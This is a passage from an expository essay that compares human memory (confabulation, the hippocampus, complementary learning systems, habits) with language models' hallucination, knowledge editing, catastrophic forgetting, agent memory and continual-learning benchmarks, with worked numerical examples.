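The vector k represents the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and v is the output that makes the model answer "Rome". Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which keys commonly occur, and using it keeps the change to other facts small. After such an edit, the model also gave the new answer to reworded prompts.

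This is good evidence that those weights affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the model stores the fact there. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had not located it.

Edits also have side effects that make editing a poor way to keep a model's knowledge up to date. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also put it in Italy, but Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that editing methods often failed to update such related facts. Stating the new fact in the context window worked better. When Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) made many edits in a row, the models gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, until a single further edit could ruin a model.

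### Confabulation and hallucination

Some people with damage to the lower frontal lobes confabulate, meaning they describe events that never happened and believe what they say. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital might report being at the office that morning.

Healthy people make related errors about the source of a memory. Elizabeth Loftus (1975) showed students a film of a car on a country road, then asked some of them how fast it was going when it passed the barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17% of these students said they had seen one, compared with 3% of the others. The misled students remembered the barn from the question and attributed it to the film.

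A language model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact. The result resembles confabulation, but the causes differ. The students in Loftus's experiments mixed up two sources, whereas training adjusts a model's weights without recording which document each piece of information came from. A model citing a reference from its weights may therefore produce one that is plausible but false.

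HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests this with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more questions. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, search cut its rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but the sources it cited still failed to support its claims 29.5% of the time, down from 83.9% without search.

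The wording of a question can mislead models as well as people. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested mostly small, older models on nonexistent concepts. The models wrongly said a concept existed 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did, but made up an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

### Measured rates and abstention rules

If a test gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a model will score highest on average by always guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks are scored this way and so reward hallucination.

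Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, penalises guessing in its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A correct answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and a refusal scores zero. The total is scaled to range from −100 to 100. A model with probability p of being right gains 2p − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half.

The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly out of those the model did not get right, not out of all questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 67.2% of questions correctly, a record at the time, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Since that rate applies only to the remaining 32.8%, the model answered about 24% of all questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5 had answered 65.4% correctly and about 22% wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions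 correctly but also guessed more often instead of declining to answer, so both models had a net score (correct minus wrong) of about 43.

Other Claude models changed in the same way. Claude Opus 5 gained seven points of accuracy over Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5.

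In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that on the revised test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, but a hallucination rate of 59%. Google's models guessed far less, with rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's net score of 54 was the highest in early November and implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

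Refusals can also change a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of five models, at 5.0%, when the researchers counted package mentions. When they counted whole answers instead, its rate was the lowest, at 2.2%, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests.

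### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could not then answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" The researchers named this failure the reversal curse. They also found that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

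Not every sentence is still true when reversed, since all dogs are animals but not all animals are dogs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore limits the term "reversal curse" to relations with a proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of".

Probability theory links the two directions:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

A language model does not use this formula to answer questions. Training on "A is B" makes the model more likely to produce B after A, but not necessarily A after B. People's recall depends less on direction. After learning pairs of words, they recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first, though most would struggle to say the alphabet backwards.

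Models still failed to reverse facts in 2026 experiments. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on facts in one direction, and it got almost none of the reversed questions right. Changing the training data raised its success rate to 50%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) ruled out misunderstanding of inverse relations as the cause. Once the training data included both orders, the models were about equally accurate in each direction.

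The failure therefore comes from the order of the training text, not from a limit on what a transformer can learn. Large models are trained on famous facts in both orders, so the failure probably affects them mostly on obscure facts. When a fact is in the context window, models can usually use it in either direction.

### Facts that have changed

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a cutoff of September 2021, a gap of 18 months. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with a cutoff of May 2026, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports, a gap of only two months. After release, the time since the cutoff keeps growing while the weights stay fixed. Opus 5 therefore needs outside information to answer questions about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

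A model's stated cutoff can also be misleading. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that models' knowledge of some sources was older than the stated cutoff, partly because recent collections of web pages contain many old copies of those sources.

People have trouble replacing facts too. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave people reports of a warehouse fire that mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet. They later told them that the closet had been empty, but many readers still blamed the paint and gas. The readers could remember the correction, whereas a correction made in conversation doesn't change a model's weights.

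Developers usually deal with outdated facts by giving the model web search or a database. The database must be up to date, and the model must follow the retrieved text over its weights, which it doesn't always do. Roynard cites results from BEAM, a test of external memory systems, in which all scored below 0.05 out of 1 at resolving contradictions in 10 million tokens of material. They scored 0.26 to 0.39 at updating knowledge. Roynard recommends keeping the old and new claims together, with their sources, and marking which one replaced the other.

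### Is this faculty already complete?

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that models already had far more knowledge than any human and that ordinary engineering could fix hallucination. At the time, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's models hallucinated much less often.

They were right about breadth, and progress since then partly supports their view of hallucination. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience that November, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions. But the high hallucination rates of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra show that knowing more facts does not by itself make a model guess less.

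Training a model to refuse more often is not enough either. In *PhantomBench*, the models that were best at declining to explain invented concepts also tended to decline to explain real ones. A useful model has to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, which psychologists count as part of metacognition. How well it must do this depends on the job. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

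Updating is a separate problem, because even a model that never guessed would go out of date. Web search can supply recent news, but a company's prices and procedures are often not on the web. A forecaster who counts semantic memory as complete therefore still has to explain how a model will keep up with facts that change at work, whether through a well-maintained database or updates to its weights.

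## Episodic memory and learning after deployment

People can store a single event in episodic memory and learn from it, and over time many such events also change their general knowledge. A deployed language model does neither by itself, because its weights stay fixed and it keeps nothing from one session to the next. Developers have built several substitutes. In a 2026 test of twelve systems, the best achieved about a quarter of the improvement that experience could have brought.

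### How the hippocampus stores an event

Suppose a cook watches Ana eat satay on a terrace and break out in hives. The taste, the place and the rash activate neurons in different parts of the cortex, and the brain has to link them after a single occurrence. Park (2026), in *Position*, summarises the standard account of how the hippocampus does this. Signals arrive from the neocortex and pass through three areas:

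1. The dentate gyrus responds with only a small share of its neurons. Two similar dinners therefore activate mostly different neurons, which neuroscientists call pattern separation.
2. The neurons in an area called CA3 connect to one another, and the links between those active at the same moment grow stronger. A few stimulations are enough.
3. An area called CA1 sends the result back to the cortex.

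The links in CA3 also allow pattern completion, in which part of an event brings back the rest. A toy version has ten units. The evening activates units 1, 4 and 7, and storing it sets the links among them to 1, while all other links stay at 0. Months later, the terrace and the smell of satay reactivate units 1 and 4. Unit 7 receives 1 + 1 = 2 and switches on, and the cook remembers the hives. Units outside the event receive 0 and stay off. Park writes this step as:

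S_retrieved = σ(A S_partial)

S_partial lists the units that the cue activates, A is the table of links, and σ keeps only the units that receive strong input. If another dinner had used units 1, 4 and 9, the same cue would also activate unit 9 and mix up the two evenings. Completion therefore works well only if the dentate gyrus has kept similar events apart.

Kazu Nakazawa and colleagues (2002) tested the role of CA3 in mice whose CA3 neurons lacked a receptor needed to strengthen connections between neurons. These mice learned the position of a platform hidden underwater as well as normal mice did, and found it again when all four landmarks around the pool were present. When the researchers removed three landmarks, normal mice still found the platform, but the altered mice did much worse.

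### Complementary learning systems

The hippocampus also reactivates patterns of activity from an event after the event is over. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton (1994) recorded neurons in the hippocampus of rats. Many of these neurons fire only when the rat is in a particular place. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept.

The theory of complementary learning systems, which McNaughton published with James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly in 1995, proposes a purpose for this replay. Their network could learn about penguins without disrupting its older knowledge only when the new examples were mixed with old ones. In life, new experiences don't come mixed with old ones like this. A visitor to the zoo may see penguins for ten minutes and then not again for years. According to the theory, the hippocampus, which is the fast store, creates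 the mixture by replaying the visit many times among other memories, so the slow store never has to absorb a new event all at once.

The theory also explains why damage to the hippocampus often erases memories from the months or years before the injury but spares older ones. According to the theory, the neocortex had not finished learning the recent events.

Later work showed that the neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. Dorothy Tse and colleagues (2007) taught rats where to dig for six flavours of food. Once the rats knew the layout, they learned two new flavours and their places in a single trial, and still remembered them after the researchers damaged the hippocampus two days later. Information that fits existing knowledge apparently needs much less replay. If the same holds for artificial networks, a model could learn a new colleague's job title more safely than a fact that contradicts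 much of its training.

### A worked example of catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They compared their neural network with people in an older experiment who had learned one set of responses to a list of words and then a different set. The people could still recall about half of the first set, but the network lost nearly all of it before it had properly learned the second.

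Two weights are enough to show the problem. Take a unit that computes:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A linear model with weights (0.5, 0.5) has learned to respond to the input (1, 1) with 1. It must now also learn to respond to (1, 0) with 0, but it currently outputs 0.5. Only the first weight contributed to this error, because the second input is zero, so training lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5. The output for (1, 0) is now correct, but the output for (1, 1) has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

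The unit did not run out of room, because the weights (0, 1) give both correct answers. Training can find them if it alternates between the examples. Suppose each step makes the smallest change that corrects the current example, so that the two weights share any correction for (1, 1) equally:

| Training example | Weights afterwards | Output for (1, 1), target 1 | Output for (1, 0), target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
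| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

The remaining error halves in each round, and the weights approach (0, 1).

The damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. If a step changes the output for input b by some amount, it changes the output for input a by that amount multiplied by (a·b)/(b·b), where a·b means multiplying the two inputs entry by entry and adding the results. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) this factor is 1, so the old answer changes by the full 0.5. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is zero, so training on one doesn't change the output for the other. This is why the sparse, separate codes of the hippocampus allow fast learning. But separate codes are bad for general knowledge, because a brain that used only them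 would learn nothing about other birds from learning that one bird lays eggs. According to complementary learning systems theory, a brain therefore needs one store with separate codes and another with overlapping codes.

### Engineering substitutes

Some engineers leave a model's weights alone and store text outside it, while others change the weights.

| Method | What it stores | When | How the model recalls it | Main weakness |
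|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Transcripts, facts or lessons, usually as text | After a step or a task | A search copies matches into the context window | The search can miss the right record or return a harmful one |
| Context summary | The model's short account of earlier work | When the context window is nearly full | The summary stays in the window | The summary may omit a detail that matters later |
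| Self-adapting models | Study notes that the model writes about new material | After the model reads the material | Directly from the weights | Later updates damage earlier ones |
| Continual backpropagation | Whatever the current training data teach | Throughout training | Directly from the weights | It keeps a network able to learn but does not protect old knowledge |
| Google's sleep phase | Recent learning, moved from fast weights to slower ones | During scheduled pauses | Directly from the weights | The model has to grow |

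### Retrieval

Like the hippocampus, an agent with retrieval can store a record after one event, and doing so doesn't disturb its older records. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares retrieval to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. However, a basic search does not complete patterns. If the note about the hives refers to Ana only as "our guest", a search for "Ana" may miss it.

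Retrieving memories from the wrong kind of task can leave an agent worse off than adding no memories. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repaired code over 12 rounds and stored instructions that had worked. An instruction learned from one family of tasks often hurt the agent's work on others. With the same stored instructions, the agent's average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it retrieved only those from the current task's family. In 27 further runs with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, retrieval by family scored 0.063 above a single shared memory and 0.055 above an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates.

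Agents can also improve their notes before saving them. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), an agent answered questions about a database, and a second process checked what it had learned against the database. On one question, an agent without memory made seven queries and failed. An agent with notes on its earlier work passed after nine queries, and one with checked notes passed after two. Keeping the whole history in the context window used 5.42 million input tokens, compared with 1.69 million for the checked notes.

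When a fact changes, an agent should keep the old version alongside the new one, as Roynard recommends. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tests whether agents do this by asking separately for the current value, the earlier value and the source, because an agent can give the current value correctly even if it has lost the earlier one.

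### Summaries written when the context fills

When a long task nearly fills the context window, many agents ask the model to summarise the work so far, then replace the older text with the summary. This is called compaction. The summary stays in the context window, so the model doesn't have to search for it, but the model has to decide what matters before it knows what it will need. A summary of a month of menu planning might keep the budget and the number of guests but drop a remark about sesame oil. Each later summary builds on the one before, so a lost detail can't be recovered unless the agent has saved the full transcript elsewhere.

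*SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), a blog post on coding agents, criticises the default summariser for favouring brevity. It recommends telling the summariser which kinds of knowledge to preserve, such as how the parts of a program fit together, and keeping a file of lasting notes that people review every quarter.

In May 2026, Anthropic automated part of this review with a scheduled process called "dreaming". *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says the process reads an agent's past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and tidies the memories. Despite its name, dreaming edits the agent's notes and does not retrain the model.

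### Updating the weights

A model could instead learn from experience by training on it, but training on raw text teaches it little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, 2025), the MIT paper that introduced the SEAL method, tested this on a model with seven billion weights. The model answered questions about short passages without seeing the passages. It got 32.7% right before training on them and only 33.5% after training on the passages themselves.

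SEAL has the model write its own study notes:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. The software trains a copy of the model on the list.
3. The copy answers questions without seeing the passage.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing lists that led to better answers.

After two rounds of this, the model answered 47.0% of questions correctly. The method had improved how the model learned, but when Zweiger and colleagues applied one update after another, the model's performance on earlier passages gradually fell.

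A common way to limit the damage is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The Transformer article likens this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes work for small changes, but they couldn't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Developers also mix old training data with new, as in the worked example.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. With some settings, accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear network would score. Networks continued to learn well when trained with continual backpropagation, a method that repeatedly resets a tiny fraction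 of the least useful units to random values. The method does nothing to preserve what a network learned on earlier tasks, so a system that learns for years would also need some protection against forgetting.

Companies have other reasons to keep weights fixed. One set of weights serves a huge number of users, and Transformer notes that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every user's feedback. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that safety tests from before release might no longer be valid for a model that had kept learning.

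### Google's sleep phase

Researchers at Google have proposed changing a model's weights on a schedule that imitates sleep. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented the design they build on as a way to reduce or even avoid catastrophic forgetting. An ordinary transformer has two speeds of memory. Attention responds to every new token, and the feed-forward layers never change after training. Nested Learning adds speeds in between by updating different blocks of weights on different schedules. One block might change every thousand tokens and the next every million.

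Fast blocks still overwrite what they have learned, so their contents have to move somewhere safer. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, divide a model's life into a wake phase, when it takes in new material, and a sleep phase, when it receives little or no input. The sleep phase has two parts, which they call memory consolidation and dreaming:

1. The model activates some unused weights in a slower block.
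2. The enlarged network trains until it can reproduce what the smaller one had learned while awake. The researchers call this upward distillation, because a smaller network usually learns from a larger one.
3. The model clears the fast weights to make room for the next wake phase.
4. In the dreaming phase, it combines randomly chosen parts of itself to generate practice examples, and trains on the most useful ones.

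The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports that models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written sources, and lost almost none of their earlier performance over several stages of learning, while ordinary training and learning from the context window both led to serious losses. It also reports that in a test like SEAL's, the sleeping model answered 48.9% of questions correctly, slightly more than SEAL.

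These results support the central claim of complementary learning systems theory, that a fast store and a slow one together forget less. They don't show that the method would work in a commercial model. Step 1 adds new weights, so a model that repeated the process every night would keep growing. The evidence on scale comes from Hope, the earlier Nested Learning model, which had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less", and that people still had to supply it with neatly packaged data.

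The sleep phase also resembles semantic memory more than episodic memory. It moves knowledge into slower weights and then clears the faster ones, so a model would still need a separate record to report when or how it learned something.

### Continual Learning Bench

To find out whether any of these methods makes an agent better at its work, researchers have to separate what the agent learns from the ability it started with. A strong model may do well on the tenth task without having learned anything from the first nine. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran every system twice on each sequence of tasks, once keeping its history and once starting afresh on each task.

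The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences, which involve repairing software, exploring a database, monitoring radio signals, estimating patient survival, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with fixed habits. Each sequence contains a hidden regularity that no model could have learned in training. In the database sequence, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

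In the radio sequence, an agent receives 90 scans and has to report every transmitter, including silent ones. If a transmitter appeared in two of the first six scans but not in the seventh, only an agent that remembers the earlier scans can still report it.

Asawa and colleagues measure learning as:

gain = (reward with history − reward without history) / (maximum reward − reward without history)

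Suppose a system averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

The twelve systems used several kinds of memory. The simplest kept the entire history in the context window. Others had the model update a notepad, or used Mem0, a retrieval system that extracts facts at each step and returns the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex summarise their history when it grows too long. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, which differs slightly from the paper, gives these average gains:

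| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 15.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | 8.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

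The table only partly supports Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. Full history did better than a notepad for Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 but worse for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mem0 had a higher gain than full history with GPT-5.4, though the paper's uncertainty around the two scores was much larger than the gap between them. The case against ACE is clearer, since it gained less than half as much as full history at more than three times the cost.

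Full history also has an advantage here that it would lose in a real job, because the sequences contain 12 to 120 problems, while an employee faces thousands in the first year.

Asawa and colleagues split each gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the task changes, when the agent has to rely on older knowledge, and plasticity is the gain on later problems. Claude Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task.

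Many failures came from learning the wrong lesson. Agents formed a mistaken belief about the database early on and kept it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In the survival studies, no system found the hidden regularity, and misleading correlations seemed to confuse them.

By December 2026 Snorkel AI had added no system newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, although its pages for other benchmarks already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores are therefore for models from the first half of the year.

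### AgentCL and later tests

Whether memory appears to help also depends on how the tasks relate to each other. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built streams of tasks in which earlier work is useful later. In programming, for instance, an agent might write a function that checks a date and later need it to sort a list of bookings. Shu and colleagues compared these streams with ordinary ones, in which earlier work was not guaranteed to be useful later.

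Agents went through a stream of tasks twice and also tried tasks from outside it. The first pass can show whether early tasks help with later ones, and the outside tasks can show whether stored experience interferes elsewhere. On the connected streams, the test clearly showed which memory designs helped agents learn. On ordinary streams and outside tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents perform worse.

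This result limits what a forecaster can conclude from a low score, because even an agent with an excellent memory gains nothing from unrelated tasks, and neither would a person. An agent that does well only on streams of connected tasks may still do poorly in an office where each day's problems have little to do with the previous day's.

Later benchmarks have used longer sequences and newer agents. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five streams of 100 tasks, and agents can write reusable skills after each task. It reports that agents generally did better working through a stream in order than doing each task separately, but the benefit varied widely between models and subjects. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested eleven model variants with fixed weights and concluded that continual learning remained a key challenge for the software around them. *From AutoResearch to Continual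 AutoResearch* (2026) extends such tests to machine learning research, where an agent forms ideas, runs experiments and carries what it has learned into the next project.

### The amnesia argument

The amnesic patient H.M. kept his intelligence, but in an office job he would not have learned from one day to the next what the boss likes or which supplier is always late. According to the amnesia argument, a deployed language model has the same limitation, so employers will not be able to replace experienced staff with it, however intelligent it becomes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, one of the argument's best-known proponents, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, according to the publication Transformer.

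Behrouz and colleagues use the same comparison to motivate their sleep phase. A person with this kind of amnesia has only the immediate present and the distant past, much as a transformer has only its context window and what it learned in training.

A.Z.'s work as a domestic worker showed that the argument depends on the job. Even H.M. did simple assembly work at a rehabilitation centre, though he could not describe it afterwards. Memory aids also make a difference. Barbara Wilson and colleagues (1997) describe a man known as J.C., who became severely amnesic as a student. Over ten years he built up a system of diaries, alarms and tape recordings. It did not restore his memory, but it helped him live alone and earn a living working for himself.

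An agent can use notes far more easily than J.C. could, because it can read hundreds of pages in seconds before each task and doesn't forget its instructions when interrupted. But it has one disadvantage. People with amnesia can still improve at some skills through practice, as H.M. did at tracing a star in a mirror, while practice doesn't change a model's fixed weights.

The argument is therefore strongest for jobs in which experience is hard to write down. An agent can store a note that Ana avoids peanuts, but it is much harder to write down how an experienced manager knows that a client is about to cancel.

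### Can notes replace a hippocampus?

Park thinks better notes would not be enough. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as human-level ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge across all cognitive tasks, and calls hippocampal explicit memory its cornerstone. Explicit memory is another name for declarative memory, while implicit memory includes habits and skills. In Park's view, language models have only implicit memory, because they learn gradually, from errors, and with activity spread across the whole network. He compares a model doing multiplication to a person working an abacus by rote, who gets the right answer without understanding numbers.

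From this he concludes that models will struggle with anything that people need explicit memory for, including learning from one example, knowing what they know, complex reasoning and long projects. He lists eight requirements for an artificial hippocampus. For instance, it must store an event after one exposure and recall the whole event from a partial cue. Prediction error must not mainly drive its updates, which rules out ordinary training and would also rule out SEAL and Google's sleep phase. A plain text store can save an event after one exposure, but it doesn't link related events unless developers add links.

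Evidence from patients counts against part of this argument. H.M. still reasoned well, although he had learned his concepts before the operation. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem's three young patients suffered brain damage much earlier in life and still gained a fair amount of factual knowledge. Park cites her study as evidence that language can develop without episodic memory. The study also suggests that much of the knowledge people reason with can develop without a healthy hippocampus.

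Park's argument is stronger on imagination. Demis Hassabis and colleagues (2007) asked five people with hippocampal damage to imagine scenes such as lying on a beach, and four produced only disconnected fragments. Even this finding is disputed, since Larry Squire and colleagues (2010) found that similar patients could imagine future events normally.

Park acknowledges that language models already do far more than human implicit memory can, which he attributes to the amount of text they learn from and a training method that no brain could use. But this makes his theory difficult to test, because he treats a model's failures as evidence that it lacks explicit memory and its successes as the result of more training data. He does propose one demanding experiment, in which developers would train a model without any multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication,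 and see whether it could multiply large numbers. He also suggests having a model track a rapidly changing situation without writing anything down. That could reveal something about the model's internal memory, but an employer would have no reason to forbid an agent from taking notes.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning an irresistible puzzle that distracts researchers. Transformer quotes his prediction that scaling existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims more modestly that AI would transform society even if models never learned continually. He could be right even if notes are a poor substitute for memory, because many valuable tasks need little experience of a particular workplace.

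Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, take a position between these. They want agents to learn quickly by storing records and putting them in the context window, and then to train the model on those records at long intervals. They argue that an agent relying on notes alone has to keep an ever-growing store or compress it and risk losing something important, and that a model with fixed weights can't adapt if its work changes fundamentally. If the memory is instead held in a second, constantly updated network, that network can suffer catastrophic forgetting too.

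The 2026 tests partly support Lambert's side. Sorting notes by task and checking them before saving both improved results without any change to the weights, so part of the shortfall comes from poor notes. The tests do not show how far such improvements can go. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates the weights, so their benchmark does not yet show whether one would do better. The benchmark also lacks a human score. Snorkel AI is collecting human results for some of the tasks, and until they are available, nobody can tell whether a 24% gain is far below what a new employee would achieve.

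## Habits, skills and learning from reward

Practice makes people faster at a job and lets them do much of it without thinking. Language models also learn from practice and reward, but nearly all of that learning happens before release. After release, an agent can save written procedures and reread them when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that procedures chosen by experts raised agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but that agents did worse with procedures they wrote themselves than with none.

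### How actions become automatic

A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers even when it no longer serves the person's goal. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give the example of a driver who has just moved house. The driver can plan a new route home from work, but may turn towards the old address while chatting to a passenger.

Habits depend on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and especially on the striatum. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire asked people to predict rain or sunshine from cards that were only loosely linked to the weather. People with amnesia improved at a normal rate over the first 50 trials but remembered little about the session. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes the chemical messenger dopamine in the striatum, remembered the session well but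 barely improved. This double dissociation suggests that habit learning and declarative memory are separate systems.

### The devaluation experiment

Edward Thorndike, an early American psychologist, thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, without the animal learning what the response is for. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. Both theories predict that a rat will press a lever for food. They differ on what the rat will do once it no longer wants the food, which psychologists test as follows:

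1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, in either a few daily sessions (four, for example) or many (fifteen).
2. The rat eats some pellets and then receives an injection that makes it ill, so it stops wanting them.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

In the last step, the experimenters withhold the pellets so that the rat can't learn anything new about the lever. If the rat was pressing to get pellets, it should now press less than a rat that never became ill. If it was pressing out of habit, the illness should make no difference.

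Rats that have been ill press much less if they have had only a few training sessions, but keep pressing if they have had many. Brain damage can reverse either result. Rats with damage to the outer, upper part of the striatum still respond to the reward's loss of value after long training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, keep pressing even after short training.

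Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of practice. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) describe rats that could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another. Even after long training, these rats cut back on the action whose food had lost its value.

The evidence in people is weaker. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory. People clearly do things automatically, but a forecaster can't assume that a certain number of repetitions turns an office task into a habit in this strict sense.

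### Prediction errors

Reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward, offers an explanation of how habits form. The system stores a number V(s) for each situation s, which estimates the reward still to come. After it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then corrects its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

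The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how much of the error each trial corrects.

Suppose V is the value of being at the lever and pressing it. Each press earns a reward of 1, no later situation matters, α is 0.1 and V starts at 0.

| Trial | V before | δ | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
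| 10 | 0.613 | 0.387 | 0.651 |

After n trials V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so it rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1.

If the rat now becomes ill and stops wanting the pellets, V stays at 0.651, because falling ill away from the lever produces no prediction error for pressing it. V falls only when the rat presses again and gets nothing of value. One such press lowers V to 0.586, and ten lower it to 0.227.

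A planner instead stores how likely pressing the lever is to produce a pellet and how much a pellet is worth, here 1. Whenever it has to choose, it multiplies the two to estimate the value of pressing. When a pellet's worth drops to 0, the estimate also drops to 0, before the planner has pressed the lever again.

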